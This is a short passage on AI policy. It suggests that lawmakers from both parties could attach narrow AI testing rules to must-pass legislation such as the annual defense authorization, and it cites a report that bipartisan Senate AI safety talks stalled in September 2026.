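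Finally, a few members of both parties could agree on narrow testing rules and attach them to a bill Congress must pass, such as the annual defense authorization. Supporters of nuclear power and energy research used this method successfully. It doesn't require a mass movement, but the members must first agree on what to attach. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled in September 2026, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.
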